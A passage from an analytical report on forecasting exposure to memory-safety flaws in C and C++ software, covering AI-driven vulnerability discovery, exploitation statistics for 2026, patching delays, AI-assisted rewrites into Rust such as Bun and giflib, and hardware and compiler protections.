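In the example with 100 easy flaws and 900 hard ones, the defender fixes 125 flaws, an eighth of the total, which cuts the attacker's finds by more than half, from 125 to 59. If all 1,000 flaws were equally easy to find, fixing 125 would cut the attacker's finds by only an eighth. A large pool of flaws weakens the defence most when attackers and defenders find flaws at random.

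The two sides of the debate about whether software can run out of flaws recommend different strategies. In *An Analysis of How Many Undiscovered Vulnerabilities Remain in Information Systems*, Spring (2023) uses the theory of computation to argue that undiscovered vulnerabilities are effectively unlimited. He recommends distributing patches quickly and designing systems that withstand attacks, while keeping up good engineering. In The Next Web's *Mozilla patched 271 Firefox bugs found by Anthropic’s Mythos*, Bobby Holley, Firefox's chief technology officer, says that the defects are "finite" and that defenders can "finally find them all".

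Spring writes about software in general and gives no number for a particular program. Holley may be right that one browser has a finite number of flaws, but they could still outlast any forecast of one to five years. Neither claim provides a value for the overlap between attackers and defenders.

The overlap between the flaws two defenders find is the best available substitute for the overlap between defenders and attackers, but it is imperfect. Atefi and colleagues identified 37 Chromium and 18 Firefox flaws that attackers had used. These flaws were more severe than the ones outside researchers reported, and a larger share of them were in stable releases. The samples are small, but they suggest that attackers concentrate on particular flaws, so a defender who scans everything equally may fix many flaws that no attacker would have used.

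For well-scanned software, a reasonable starting estimate is that defenders will already have fixed 50% of the vulnerabilities attackers find, with a range of 20% to 80%. This is close to the 57% overlap in Anthropic's core directories and the 60% in Groß's corrected experiments on Chrome. The low end allows for attackers with unusual tools or more patience. For software that no defender scans, the value is zero.

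## Finding which C and C++ systems stay exposed

Scanning lowers exposure only if the maker fixes the flaws found and the fixes reach the machines in use. Much C and C++ software lacks one of these steps, so the amount of old C in a product is, alone, a poor guide to how exposed its users are. A forecaster can sort systems better by asking how much C and C++ they contain, whether the code is still changing, whether anyone scans and fixes it, and whether the fixes reach installed copies.

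### What each answer changes

A forecaster can estimate the number of latent memory-safety flaws by multiplying the amount of C and C++ code by a flaw density for code of that age. *Exploring Memory Safety in Critical Open Source Projects*, published by CISA and partner agencies in June 2024, is the broadest survey of critical open-source software. Of the 172 projects examined, 52% contained code in memory-unsafe languages, and that code made up 55% of the lines across all the projects. In the ten largest projects, the median share was 62.5%. The agencies also examined three projects written in memory-safe languages and found that all three depended on components in unsafe ones, so a forecaster has to count a product's libraries too. The percentages have probably fallen since then as developers add Rust, but the number of old lines falls only when somebody deletes or replaces them.

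Code that is still changing gains new flaws, but only this code benefits when its makers switch to a memory-safe language for new work. A finished product with a million lines of C will still have them in five years, whatever its maker's policy on Rust.

Scanning and fixing determine how fast latent flaws disappear and how many of the flaws attackers find will already have a fix. If nobody maintains the code, the flaws remain and none of those attackers find will have a fix.

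The time that fixes take to arrive determines how many publicly known flaws are open on a typical machine:

known flaws left open = fixes released per year × average wait in years

Suppose developers fix 20 security flaws a year in a C library (the numbers here are illustrative). A browser that includes the library and updates within a week has 0.4 of these flaws unpatched on average. A firewall whose owner takes six months to update has 10. A router whose maker stopped issuing updates three years ago has 60, and gains 20 more each year.

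### What attackers exploited in 2026

Attacks this year have shifted towards flaws that already had a fix. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026), published on 30 September, reports that monthly vulnerability disclosures rose from 5,045 in January to 10,740 in August. It also reports that attackers exploited 141 flaws in those eight months, an average of 18 a month, compared with 127 in all of 2025, an average of 10.5 a month.

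Zero-days rose from eight a month in 2025 to 11 in 2026. Subtracting zero-days from the total leaves about 2.5 n-days a month in 2025 and seven in 2026, so n-days account for about 60% of the total increase. The researchers think attackers may be using AI to turn published fixes into attacks, because that is easier than finding new flaws. In one case, an AI agent from the company Hacktron found a flaw in BeyondTrust's remote-access software. One group of attackers was exploiting it within four days of disclosure, and five more groups were within seven days.

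The emphasis on n-days may not last. Google counted 22 zero-days in August. Without that month, the monthly average for 2026 would be about nine, hardly more than in 2025, but a few more months like August would change the conclusion.

The study also found that 50% of the flaws AI probably discovered allowed remote code execution, against 26% of the others, and that 58% were medium risk, against 28% (Mascellino, 2026, *AI-Found Vulnerabilities More Likely to Enable RCE, Google Says*). Google attributes much of this difference to researchers directing their agents at critical infrastructure, and warns that public data undercounts AI discoveries. High-risk disclosures rose from 131 in January to 350 in August but were still only 3% of the total (ITPro, 2026, *Vulnerability disclosures are rocketing, but AI is changing the types of flaw*).

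VulnCheck's data suggest that attackers have no special preference for flaws found with AI. Garrity (2026), in *State of Exploitation 1H-2026*, matched 1,061 AI-discovered flaws against the company's catalogue of known exploited vulnerabilities. Attackers had used 14 of them, or 1.3%, compared with about 1.4% of all flaws. With only 14 cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.7% to 2.2%. The rate for AI-discovered flaws could also rise, because many of them were only weeks old. In the first half of 2026, exploited flaws took a median of 80 days from publication to enter the catalogue, down from 120 days in 2025.

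VulnCheck added 495 exploited flaws in six months, or about 83 a month, more than four times Google's number. It gathers reports from many sources, including companies that monitor WordPress plugins. *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild* (Poireault, 2026) attributes 163 of the flaws to content management systems such as WordPress, 68 to network edge devices, 44 to operating systems and 40 to server software. Edge devices, which sit between an organisation's network and the internet, had 14% of VulnCheck's total, the same share as edge and security appliances in Google's data.

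Both datasets include every class of flaw, so they overstate the danger from memory errors. The BeyondTrust flaw, for example, was a command injection. WordPress plugins are mostly written in PHP, where memory errors are rare, so eliminating all C and C++ code would barely shrink the largest group of exploited flaws in VulnCheck's catalogue.

VulnCheck also found that the number of newly exploited flaws rose by 10% from the previous six months, while the number of CVEs rose by 45%. About 200 flaws were exploited within a month of publication, almost the same as in the equivalent periods of 2024 and 2025. Attackers apparently had plenty of flaws to choose from before AI added more. A forecaster who expects ten times as many discoveries should therefore not expect ten times as many attacks, at least not over one year. Google's figure of a 71% rise in exploited flaws is a better guide to the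 upper end of the range than the growth in CVEs. The starting count and the later counts used to score the forecast should come from the same dataset.

### Finding flaws faster than people can fix them

Even Microsoft has struggled to keep up with the flaws that AI finds in its products. In April 2026 alone, Mythos Preview found 90 critical and 141 important bugs in SharePoint, the company's document-sharing software. According to a recording and slides from an internal mid-May meeting, which ProPublica viewed, the SharePoint team planned to fix the critical bugs first, start on the important ones in August, and then turn to roughly 300 moderate ones. A manager told the engineers to assume the rest of the world would catch up on 31 May. On that schedule, many important bugs would stay open for at least two months after attackers had comparable tools.

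Vinh Nguyen, a former chief AI officer at the NSA who now advises Anthropic, told ProPublica that fixing bugs in this order may underestimate the risk, because an attacker can combine several minor flaws into a serious one. Microsoft replied that it has long taken such combinations into account. It declined to say how many of the bugs it had fixed since the meeting.

Monthly patch counts show the strain more clearly. Microsoft fixed more than 200 flaws in June, a record at the time, and more than 600 in July. In *Microsoft Patch Tuesday August 2026*, Marinho (2026) counted 418 in August, 62 of them critical. These are counts of repairs, so they can be high whether the backlog is shrinking or growing. SharePoint runs largely on Microsoft's .NET platform, whose main languages are memory-safe, so migration alone would not have prevented its backlog.

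The volunteers who maintain much open-source software have less capacity to patch flaws than Microsoft. By 22 May, Anthropic had reported about 530 high- or critical-severity flaws to open-source projects, which had patched 75. A serious flaw took two weeks on average to patch. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow its reporting. By 2 November, Anthropic had reported 5,087 flaws of all severities to 680 projects, which had patched 629, or 12%.

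VulnCheck counted far fewer fixes, 217. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) explains that VulnCheck counted only the entries marked as fixed in Anthropic's public ledger, while Anthropic counts every flaw for which maintainers have released a fix, whether or not they answered the report. Anthropic's larger figure is better for a forecast. Neither figure includes the flaws that Glasswing partners such as Cisco fix in their own products, and outsiders usually cannot count those fixes.

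Anthropic's count of patched flaws stood at 421 in early September, Garrity reported, and its growth over the next eight weeks implies that projects patched roughly 26 a week. At that pace they would need more than three years to clear the other 4,458 reports. The true backlog is probably smaller, because some reports are duplicates or mistakes, and many had only just arrived. Anthropic's 37,966 candidates would overstate the backlog even more. *About this dashboard* (2026) defines candidates as every distinct crash or vulnerability hypothesis, counted before anyone has checked them.

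Companies that scan their own code can fix it faster. Customers of Claude Security, Anthropic's scanning tool for businesses, patched over 2,100 flaws with it in its first three weeks. Anthropic attributes the speed to companies fixing their own code instead of relying on volunteers. Checking flaws carefully before reporting them also seems to help. KIberblick did this in a small project, reporting 120 flaws to 15 open-source projects, and says 80% now have a fix.

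Some responses to the load could increase exposure. Since 26 October, curl has accepted reports of low- and medium-severity flaws only as public issues, so attackers can read about them before a fix exists. This is reasonable for minor flaws in a well-staffed project, but riskier if many small projects copy it. Larger companies are also taking on some of the repair work. *Red Hat's Lightwell Project Remediates 400 Open-Source Vulnerabilities* (Poireault, 2026) describes one such effort. If it and similar projects grow, the 26-a-week pace will be too pessimistic.

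### How long owners take to install a fix

Once a fix exists, exposure depends mostly on how long the owner takes to install it, and published medians range from about six weeks to five months. *Edge infrastructure under siege*, from the security company Tenable, gives a median of 146 days for the 238 flaws Tenable considers high priority and 122 days for all others. It also cites Verizon's annual breach report, where the median time to patch rose from 32 to 43 days in a year. The two companies probably measure different flaws and customers, so their medians are better treated as a range than averaged.

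If owners install fixes at a constant rate, the average wait is the median divided by 0.69, which gives 62 days for Verizon's figure and 211 for Tenable's high-priority flaws. An exploited flaw typically enters VulnCheck's catalogue 80 days after publication. Under the same assumption, 28% of machines would still be unpatched by then using Verizon's median, and 68% using Tenable's.

These estimates may be too low, since median repair times often leave out machines that nobody ever repairs. Some organisations also give up on some of their findings. In a survey of 214 experts reported by Zorz (2026) in *Nearly half of big firms shelve or close vulnerability findings*, nearly half of large enterprises closed or shelved findings they had not verified while their backlogs grew.

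### Sorting real systems

The table applies the four questions to six groups. Its entries are judgements, and individual products can differ greatly from their group.

| Group | How much C and C++ | Still changing? | Scanned and fixed? | Typical wait for an installed fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Browsers and supported operating systems | Most of the code | Quickly | Heavily | Days to weeks, longer on some phones |
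| Widely used small libraries | Often nearly all | Slowly | Well in famous projects, poorly in others | Days inside a browser, years inside a device |
| Network appliances | A large, old core | Slowly | By the bigger makers | Two to seven months |
| Home routers and other embedded devices | Most of the code | Rarely after sale | Rarely | Years, often never |
| Industrial and medical equipment | Most of the code | Rarely | Rarely | Months to years |
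| Products past their support date | Same as when supported | No | No | Never, unless the owner pays for extended support |

**Browsers and operating systems** have the most C and C++ but the best defences. AI has found hundreds of old flaws in browsers, and their makers have fixed most of those they know about. Recast Software (2026) counted 395 flaws that Chrome fixed in August across five updates. If we assume, for illustration, that the average user installed each update after a week, about 90 of these fixes would be missing at any moment. That is more than on many neglected devices, but attackers would have only days to exploit each flaw. Browser exploitation was at a historical low in 2025, according to ITPro's *Organizations hit by 90 zero-day vulnerabilities last year*, and 43 of the 90 zero-days were in enterprise products. Android phones are less well protected because the phone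 maker has to adapt and release many of the fixes.

**Small libraries** spread one flaw across many products. Anthropic reports that Mythos Preview found a flaw in wolfSSL, an encryption library written in C that billions of devices use. The flaw would have let an attacker forge the certificates that prove a website is genuine. The library's developers have fixed it, but a device is safe only after its maker builds the new version into an update and the owner installs it. A small library is easier to rewrite than a browser, but the rewritten version would reach old devices no faster than a patch.

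The evidence of attacks is strongest for **network appliances**, such as firewalls and remote-access gateways. Over 65% of the exploited flaws in edge devices in Google's study were high or critical risk. *Vulnerabilities grew like weeds in 2025, but only 1% were weaponized* reports that many network devices run code that has changed little in about a decade, and that attackers have copies of this code and analyse them automatically. Keeping source code private gives only limited protection, because it leaks and attackers can use AI to examine compiled programs.

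Owners can also see little of what happens inside their appliances, so they may not notice a break-in. After Citrix fixed two exploited zero-days in its NetScaler appliances in September, the technology chief of Google's security firm Mandiant told customers to look for signs of compromise before patching. Installing a fix closes that flaw but does not remove an attacker who is already inside. Makers are scanning more, and Anthropic reported in May that Palo Alto Networks' latest release had over five times its usual number of patches, which owners now have to install.

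**Home routers and other embedded devices** often get few fixes, and often no one installs them. Google's researchers named the router firmware company Totolink among the handful of vendors responsible for many of this year's disclosures. Disclosing a flaw does little to protect a router owner who never checks for updates. Obscurity also protects these devices less than it used to. According to Google, SecurityWeek reports, a Chinese hacking group used AI to research flaws in embedded devices, including TP-Link firmware. That fits Schneier and Lie's caveat that an expert user can make up for a model's lack of familiarity with such software.

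Public data is weakest for industrial and medical equipment. Owners may need to halt production or wait for the maker's approval before installing a fix. In 2022 the FBI cited research that found known critical vulnerabilities in 53% of connected medical and other internet-linked devices in hospitals. That figure predates large-scale AI vulnerability hunting and counts only known flaws. Low counts of exploited flaws in this sector are weak evidence of safety, because fewer people look for attacks there. Many machines are on separate networks, so the forecaster needs to estimate how many an attacker can reach.

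**Products past their support date** become easier to attack even if nobody studies them, because attackers can use each fix to the current version to find the same flaw in the old one. If AI triples the number of fixes in the code the two versions share, the old version will collect publicly known, unpatched flaws three times as fast. Some customers can still get updates after the official end of support. Microsoft ended free support for Windows 10 in October 2025 but sells businesses up to three more years of security updates. A forecaster should therefore count the machines that actually receive updates.

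Unsupported devices and home routers are likely to have the most unpatched flaws per machine. Network appliances probably matter more to an organisation, because attackers already target them and can often use one to enter the rest of the network.

### What governments ask for

US agencies have mostly tried to persuade software makers to migrate. CISA's 2023 paper on memory-safe roadmaps urged them to publish plans for eliminating memory errors from their products. CISA and the FBI later set 1 January 2026 as the target date for publishing a roadmap for existing products written in memory-unsafe languages, but exempted products whose support will end before 2030. The June 2025 guidance from the NSA and CISA recommends gradual adoption, starting with new code, and accepts that a complete rewrite is often impractical. None of this is binding on private companies, and there seems to be no official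 count of how many have published a roadmap. Because a roadmap only describes planned changes, a forecaster should not lower the estimate of latent flaws until the code has changed.

The binding US measures concern patching and replacement, and they apply to federal civilian agencies, not private owners. Garrity cites two CISA directives from the first half of 2026. One addresses edge devices past their support date, and the other calls for patches within as little as three days for the most dangerous flaws, such as those that attackers already use. Three days is far below either published median, so even partial compliance would sharply reduce the agencies' n-day exposure.

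The EU has gone further with the Cyber Resilience Act, a 2024 law on products with digital elements. Makers must handle vulnerabilities and provide free security updates throughout a support period of at least five years, unless people are likely to use the product for less time. The Act doesn't require memory-safe languages. Makers that find a flaw in an open-source component must report it to the maintainer and share any fix they have written, which could give volunteers patches as well as reports. Medical devices and cars fall outside the Act because other EU rules cover them.

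Under the Act as adopted, makers have had to report actively exploited flaws to the authorities since 11 September 2026, with a first warning within 24 hours. The other main duties start on 11 December 2027 and generally don't cover products already on the market unless the maker substantially changes them. These duties will have almost no effect on a one-year forecast from December 2026. By December 2031 they will have applied to four years of sales, so if factories replaced their controllers evenly over 20 years (an assumption for illustration), the duties would cover about a fifth of the controllers in use.

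## Estimating what rewriting and other protections can remove

Maintainers of old C and C++ code can keep fixing it, rewrite it in a memory-safe language, or keep it and add protections that stop many memory errors from doing harm. In 2024, Google argued for leaving old code in place, because a rewrite spends effort where the fewest flaws remain. A rewrite also throws away years of small fixes and can add logic bugs, as the 44 CVEs in Ubuntu's rewritten commands showed.

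In 2026, AI reopened the question of whether to rewrite old code by finding more flaws in it than the decay formula implied and by making translation into Rust cheap. A rewrite can remove flaws that no current tool can find, whereas scanning and patching removes only the flaws that scanners detect. The better option depends mostly on how many flaws survive translation and how many the scanners miss.

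### Google's rewrite of giflib

giflib is a C library of about 3,000 lines that reads and writes GIF images. Google's *Scaling Memory Safety* presents its AI-assisted rewrite in Rust as a way to deal with memory errors in code that Google depends on. A Taiwanese news report, 何 (2026), *谷歌Gemini AI助C程式碼移植Rust 意外揪出零日漏洞*, describes the method. Two Google engineers had the company's Gemini model translate the code while keeping the library's original interface, so that programs using the C version could switch without changes.

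The engineers checked the result with differential testing, which means feeding the same inputs to both versions and comparing the outputs. The two versions produced bit-identical images from more than 30 million real GIF files. The engineers also fuzzed the code for six days with 200 million generated inputs.

The fuzzing exposed two problems in the C original: a mishandled edge case in decompression and an out-of-bounds write. Outside researchers later reported the write as CVE-2026-26740, but Google's production systems were already running the Rust version. The write came from a recent patch to an old library, so it doesn't contradict the claim that older code is safer, but it does show that continuing to patch C can add new memory errors.

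The Rust version ran about as fast as the C version. Google also removed the operating-system sandboxes that had isolated image decoding, which shortened the slowest responses. Removing them reduced the protection slightly, since a sandbox also contains errors in any remaining unsafe code.

People still had to correct how the model handled memory ownership and lifetimes, especially where the Rust code meets C. InfoQ's *Google Rewrites Critical C Dependencies to Rust Using AI and Differential Fuzzing* (2026) concludes that AI translations need continuing human oversight. giflib was also an easy case to check because it is small and millions of test files already exist.

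### How well AI translates larger programs

DARPA, the US military's research agency, funds a programme called TRACTOR (Translating All C to Rust), and MIT Lincoln Laboratory tests the translators that the programme's teams build. *TRACTOR Benchmark for Evaluating C to Rust Translators* (Okhravi, Ogden and colleagues, 2026) describes two sets of tests, each with tens of C programs, and three larger projects, all released by September 2026. The benchmark measures correctness, safety, speed, and how closely the result resembles Rust that a person would write. The laboratory publishes the scores separately from the paper.

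Two papers report results for whole projects. *Documentation-Guided Agentic Codebase Migration from C to Rust* (Le-Anh, Le and colleagues, 2026) presents RustPrint, which documents the C project and then uses that documentation as the plan for the Rust version. *Req2Rust* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) takes a similar approach to C++, starting from a list of behaviours the new version must preserve. Both papers compare their system with Claude Code, Anthropic's general coding agent, working without such a plan.

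| System | What it translated | Tests passed | Tests passed by Claude Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| RustPrint with Kimi K2 | 8 C projects of 11,000 to 84,000 lines | 95.2% | 79.9% |
| RustPrint with GPT-5.4 | The same 8 projects | 98.7% | No comparable figure |
| Req2Rust with DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 7 C++ projects | 91.9% | 69.5% |
| Req2Rust with DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 5 modules of the OpenHarmony operating system | 87.9% | 45.4% |

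All these translations compiled, while two earlier AI translators failed on all eight C projects. But about one test in 77 still fails in the best result, and one in eight fails in the OpenHarmony result. No maintainer would release a library in that state, so the figures measure how much work remains for people or further rounds of AI repair. The models in these studies are no longer the strongest, so forecasters should expect higher scores from newer ones.

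C2Rust, an older translator that follows fixed rules, converted all eight C projects, but it keeps most of C's pointer handling and so produces Rust full of unsafe code. An AI system that redesigns the program can avoid this. With GPT-5.4, 98.5% of the files RustPrint produced had no unsafe blocks. However, redesigning a program creates more chances to change what it does.

### Why passing tests does not prove equal behaviour

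No test suite covers every input, but a very large one can show that two programs rarely differ on ordinary inputs. The giflib comparison found no differences between the original and the Rust version in 30 million GIF files. If a share q of ordinary files came out differently in the Rust version, the chance of seeing no difference in n files would be about e^(−qn), which falls to 5% when q is 3/n. With 30 million files, it is reasonable to conclude that fewer than one ordinary file in 10 million would differ. The test provides little evidence about files that attackers design.

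Bun, a program that runs JavaScript outside the browser, is the largest example. It was written in Zig, which, like C, leaves memory management to the programmer. Bun's creator, who now works at Anthropic, describes the port to Rust in Sumner (2026), *Rewriting Bun in Rust*. He ran up to 64 copies of Claude at once and converted 535,496 lines in 11 days, for about $165,000 at the model's public prices. He estimates that three engineers would have needed a year. Before he merged the port, it passed Bun's entire test suite, which makes over a million checks on each of the main platforms. It still introduced 19 known regressions, all of which the team has fixed.

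Most of the regressions came from code that looks the same in both languages but means different things. In one case, a sanity check also performed a step that the program needed. Zig runs such checks in every build, but Rust leaves the equivalent out of release builds, so the step was missing from the released version even though the developers' own builds worked.

Identical behaviour isn't quite the right goal for security either, because the Rust version ought to behave differently where the C program would corrupt memory. The C standard doesn't define what should happen in such cases. Okhravi and colleagues currently leave known examples of these cases out of their automatic scoring and assess them informally, so the automatic score omits the inputs that matter most to an attacker.

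The way a tester isolates code can also hide a flaw. Runtime Verification, a company that checks software mathematically, rewrote a piece of the Linux kernel affected by CVE-2024-53104, a flaw in which the kernel wrote more items than it had reserved memory for. The team kept the step that counts the items in its copy of the C code, because a test that supplied plenty of memory would have removed the flaw.

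Other teams want to prove that translations are correct instead of testing them. Galois' *CRISP & CLEAR* describes a tool under development that would formally verify that a C program and its Rust translation behave the same way, including when several operations run at the same time.

### What Bun's port kept from the original

A translation that passes every test may still contain the original's memory errors. Bun (2026) published an audit of the port on 21 May, a week after the merge and before any release. The audit, labelled "AI generated", counts 13,365 unsafe blocks and estimates that developers could convert about 9,300 of them to safe code and would have to keep about 4,000. Two-thirds come from three causes: performance, habits carried over from Zig, and calls to C and C++ libraries. Two AI classifiers independently judged samples of the blocks, and a third resolved their disagreements.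 The split between removable and necessary blocks is approximate because only the four largest patterns have figures based on individual blocks.

The audit also lists functions that the port presents as safe but can break the memory rules when other code calls them. These worry a forecaster more than the total because a reviewer who reads only the unsafe blocks can miss them.

By July, about 27,000 of the 780,000 lines in Bun's port were inside unsafe blocks, according to Sumner. That share, about 4%, is the same as in Android's Rust. Android's developers mostly isolate unsafe code in small units, but Bun's port deliberately follows the Zig line by line, so its unsafe code handles raw pointers throughout the program, much as the original did. Two codebases with the same share of unsafe lines can therefore have very different numbers of flaws.

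Bun's port from Zig to Rust removed some of the original risk. The port inherited a bug from the Zig code that could make the program write one position past the end of a list. Rust stops the program when this happens, whereas the Zig version on macOS and Linux would have carried on and written there. But Zig offers the same check, which Bun's developers had turned off on those systems for speed, so they could have had part of the port's benefit by changing a compiler setting.

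The port became the released version of Bun with Bun 1.4 on 20 August, 14 weeks after the merge (Bun, 2026). Before the release, the team completed 11 rounds of AI security review and ran Bun's input parsers 100 billion times under a fuzzer, which led to about 15 fixes. The code still had about 13,000 unsafe keywords in July, seven weeks after the audit, so the clean-up had barely begun. Sumner expects the count to fall as the team reworks the code.

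Prisma, a database company that tested the port in production, found that it behaved better than the previous stable release but that the unsafe code still needed auditing. Piirainen, however, criticises the repeated delays and a queue of more than 5,000 open code changes in *Bun 1.4 Rust rewrite is not looking good*. The latest release covered in Sumner's *Bun v1.4.3* (2026) fixed another 166 issues on 10 October. Most of these are ordinary bugs, and none of the figures shows how many memory-safety flaws remain.

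Nobody seems to have measured what share of memory-safety flaws survives a port like this. If flaws were spread evenly across the code, the 4% of lines in unsafe blocks would keep about 4% of them, but flaws are probably more common where code handles raw pointers. Even after the planned clean-up, 30% of the unsafe blocks would remain. A reasonable starting estimate for a fresh port is that 15% of flaws survive, with a range of 4% to 30%, and more before any clean-up. Nearly all the flaws could survive in C2Rust's output. For a careful redesign, the 1 flaw per MLOC suggested earlier for well-reviewed Rust is a better guide.

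### Comparing a rewrite with continued scanning

The comparison uses the earlier example of a million lines of ten-year-old C++, in which 178 of 1,000 memory-safety flaws remain. A similar program that nobody has searched still has all 1,000. The scanning row uses the same AI discovery rates as before and assumes that somebody fixes every flaw found.

| Illustration (invented numbers) | Well-searched code | Unsearched code |
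|---|---|---|
| Latent memory-safety flaws today | 178 | 1,000 |
| After two years of AI scanning and fixing | 37 | 44 |
| Straight after a line-by-line port (15% survive) | 27 | 150 |
| Straight after a careful redesign in Rust | about 1 | about 1 |

For well-searched code, a quick port does little better than two years of scanning, and it adds new logic bugs. For unsearched code, scanning works better than an unscanned port. The best results come from a redesign, or from a port that people keep scanning and cleaning up.

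The comparison is sensitive to the share of hidden flaws. If it were 40% instead of 10%, scanning the well-searched code for two years would leave about 150 flaws and the port about 70. A forecaster who believes that today's models still miss many flaws should expect a larger benefit from rewriting.

Makers can also rewrite only the most exposed part. Google's *Bringing Rust to Pixel Baseband* (2026) describes adding a Rust library for DNS, the internet's address book, to a phone modem's C and C++ firmware. Suppose that 5% of a product's code handles data from strangers and has 1,000 flaws per million lines, while the whole product averages 300. Replacing that 5% removes about 17% of the flaws, and probably a larger share of those that attackers can reach.

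Some C and C++ will survive even an ambitious rewriting programme. In his talk *Memory Safety at Scale*, Google engineer Rebert (2026) expects parts of kernels and open-source libraries to stay in those languages. He also notes that a safe language can't enforce its rules on hardware, and that rewriting V8, which generates machine code while it runs, would not solve all its memory problems.

### Protections that leave the code in place

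Protections work on code that nobody has rewritten, and most of them turn a possible takeover into a crash. They therefore reduce the harm from a flaw but not the number of flaws.

A hardened memory allocator would have contained the one flaw in Android's Rust, and can also delay reusing memory that the program has freed. It can't stop an overflow that stays within a single block, and it doesn't manage the stack, where functions keep their temporary data. Programs that manage their own pools of memory lose much of the benefit.

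C and C++ programs can also check that each access to a list stays within its bounds, as Java and Go do. A compiler can add these checks where it knows the list's length, and a hardened C++ standard library can add them to its own lists. Old C code often passes an address without a length, so programmers have to add the length. Bounds checks don't prevent the use of freed memory, which accounted for half of Chromium's serious memory errors.

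Memory tagging needs support from the processor, so an update can't add it to devices whose chips lack it. In Arm's version, each 16-byte piece of memory carries one of 16 tags, and the address the program uses carries a matching tag. If the tags differ, the processor reports an error and can stop the program. The allocator changes the tag when the program frees memory, so the old address usually stops working. Tagging therefore covers both overflows and uses of freed memory. With random tags, a wrong access still matches by chance one time in 16, so tagging catches about 94% of single attempts. An attacker who can retry after each crash has better odds.

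Okhravi and colleagues list two decades of compiler defences, sandboxes and analysis tools, and conclude that none eliminated the underlying classes of flaw. Before the port, Bun's developers ran memory-error detectors on every change and fuzzed continuously, but they still had use-after-free bugs to fix.

Machine-checked proof goes further by showing that code obeys a stated rule for every input. A person or an AI writes the mathematical argument, and a small program checks each step. In October 2026, Anthropic and the verification company Theorem applied this method to 123 libraries. AI has made such proofs far easier to write. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* reports that a team of agents completed a checked proof of that theorem in under two weeks.

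For software, the harder part is stating what to prove. For Fermat's theorem, a separate tool confirmed that the statement matched the one in an existing mathematical library. Most C libraries have no existing statement to compare against. Writing down their memory rules is easier than writing down everything they should do, and AI is good at it. Galois' *Escaping Isla Nublar* reports that OpenAI's o3 model, released in 2025, wrote acceptable memory rules for 28 of 31 C functions on the first attempt. A tool checked these rules by running the functions on generated inputs, which is weaker evidence than a proof.

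A proof of memory safety doesn't rule out logic bugs, and it depends on assumptions about everything outside the functions it covers. Bae traces some of the flaws in Rust's standard library to unsafe code that relied on the underlying system behaving correctly. A forecaster should count a library as proved only for the stated property, and only on machines that run the proved version.

### Entering replacement and protection in a forecast

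Replacement enters the forecast as the share of the original code that makers replace each year:

flaws left = N × (1 − s × T × (1 − k))

Replacing code removes N × s × T × (1 − k) memory-safety flaws, where N is the number of latent flaws that would otherwise remain, s is the share of the original code replaced each year, T is the number of years, and k is the share of flaws that survives replacement. If s is 2% and k is 15%, five years of replacement removes 8.5% of the flaws. If s is 20%, it removes 85%.

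Protection depends on the machines in use:

share still exploitable = 1 − c × b

Here c is the share of machines that have the protection, and b is the share of flaws that it stops attackers from using. Suppose a phone model and a factory controller model each have 1,000 latent flaws, and every new device has memory tagging that blocks 90% of them. Owners replace their phones over five years and their controllers over 20.

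| Illustration after five years (invented numbers) | Phone | Factory controller |
|---|---|---|
| Share of old code replaced each year | 2% | 0% |
| Flaws left after replacement | 915 | 1,000 |
| Share of devices with tagging | 100% | 25% |
| Exploitable flaws on the average device | about 92 | 775 |

The average for controllers does not show that three-quarters of them still have all 1,000 exploitable flaws. Protections tend to arrive together on new, well-maintained machines, so the forecaster should calculate each group of machines separately instead of multiplying market-wide average coverage rates. Replacement code also reduces exposure only once users have it. According to Botmonster Tech's *Big Rust rewrites of 2026* (2026), Ubuntu switched its copy, move and delete commands to Rust only in version 26.10.

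For large C and C++ products, 2% a year is a reasonable starting value for s, with a range of 0% to 10%. The low value reflects current practice, in which Linux, Windows, Android and Git are adding Rust around their old code. The high value allows for the possibility that translating old code becomes cheap. For a small library whose maintainers have decided to rewrite it, a forecaster should instead estimate the chance that they finish within the period. For systems with no maintainer, s should be zero.

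### The Great Refactor's target and the pace so far

The most ambitious public plan is *The Great Refactor* (2025), from the Institute for Progress (IFP), a US think tank. It proposes a non-profit organisation that would use AI to rewrite 100 million lines of critical open-source code in Rust before 2030, for about $100 million. daily.dev's *AI code transforms C to Rust for safer software*, a summary of an IEEE Spectrum article, lists securing that money among the main challenges. It also says AI can reliably translate up to 5,000 lines with human oversight. Bun's port has since exceeded that limit by a factor of 100.

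If the project started from nothing in December 2026, it would have to convert about 33 million lines a year, equivalent to about 60 programs the size of Bun. The AI rewrites described here that are complete and in production total about 540,000 lines, or 0.5% of the target. Of those, only giflib's 3,000 lines were originally C.

The time needed to check and adopt translated code is a bigger obstacle to rewriting than the price of translation. Bun's port cost about 31 cents per original line in model use, compared with $1 per line in the proposal's budget. The port took 11 days to write and 14 more weeks to reach a stable release, even with a full-time team and an exceptionally thorough test suite.

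IFP expected human review to become the main bottleneck, and a rough calculation supports this. The proposal would fund a team of tens of people. If 30 of them reviewed code full-time for five years, each would have to cover about 2,700 lines every working day. Automated checks would have to replace most line-by-line reading, so quality would depend on tests that many neglected libraries don't have. IFP wants to favour libraries with good tests, which leaves out some of the code that most needs replacing.

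A forecaster could give about a 5% chance that 100 million lines will be rewritten and in use by the end of 2029, and should raise that estimate if AI-written replacements for well-known C libraries start shipping every month.

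## Forecasting the shift toward logic bugs

Rewriting old code in a memory-safe language removes most memory errors, but it leaves logic bugs, which are mistakes in what the program allows, and can add new ones. Logic bugs should therefore make up a larger share of the remaining flaws as migration proceeds. Published predictions of a shift often concern researchers' attention or the abilities of AI tools. Drescher (2026), in *How To Fuzz for Logic Bugs?*, says that researchers' attention is moving towards logic bugs because of languages like Rust. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) says that AI models are getting better at finding such bugs. Neither says that software will contain more of them.

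A forecaster should estimate the number of logic bugs separately from their share of all vulnerabilities, because the share rises as memory errors disappear, even if developers add no new logic bugs.

### Splitting Android's totals

The number of Android flaws unrelated to memory safety rose from about 70 in 2019 to about 150 in 2022. These figures are calculated from the number of memory-safety flaws and their share of all Android flaws. For 2024, Google projected 36 memory-safety flaws and gave their share as 24%.

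| Year | Memory-safety flaws | Share of all flaws | Other flaws (calculated) | Range from rounding the share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 223 | 76% | 70 | 69 to 72 |
| 2022 | 85 | 36% | 151 | 148 to 154 |
| 2024, Google's projection | 36 | 24% | 114 | 111 to 117 |
| 2024, if the count was 50 | 50 | 24% | 158 | 154 to 163 |

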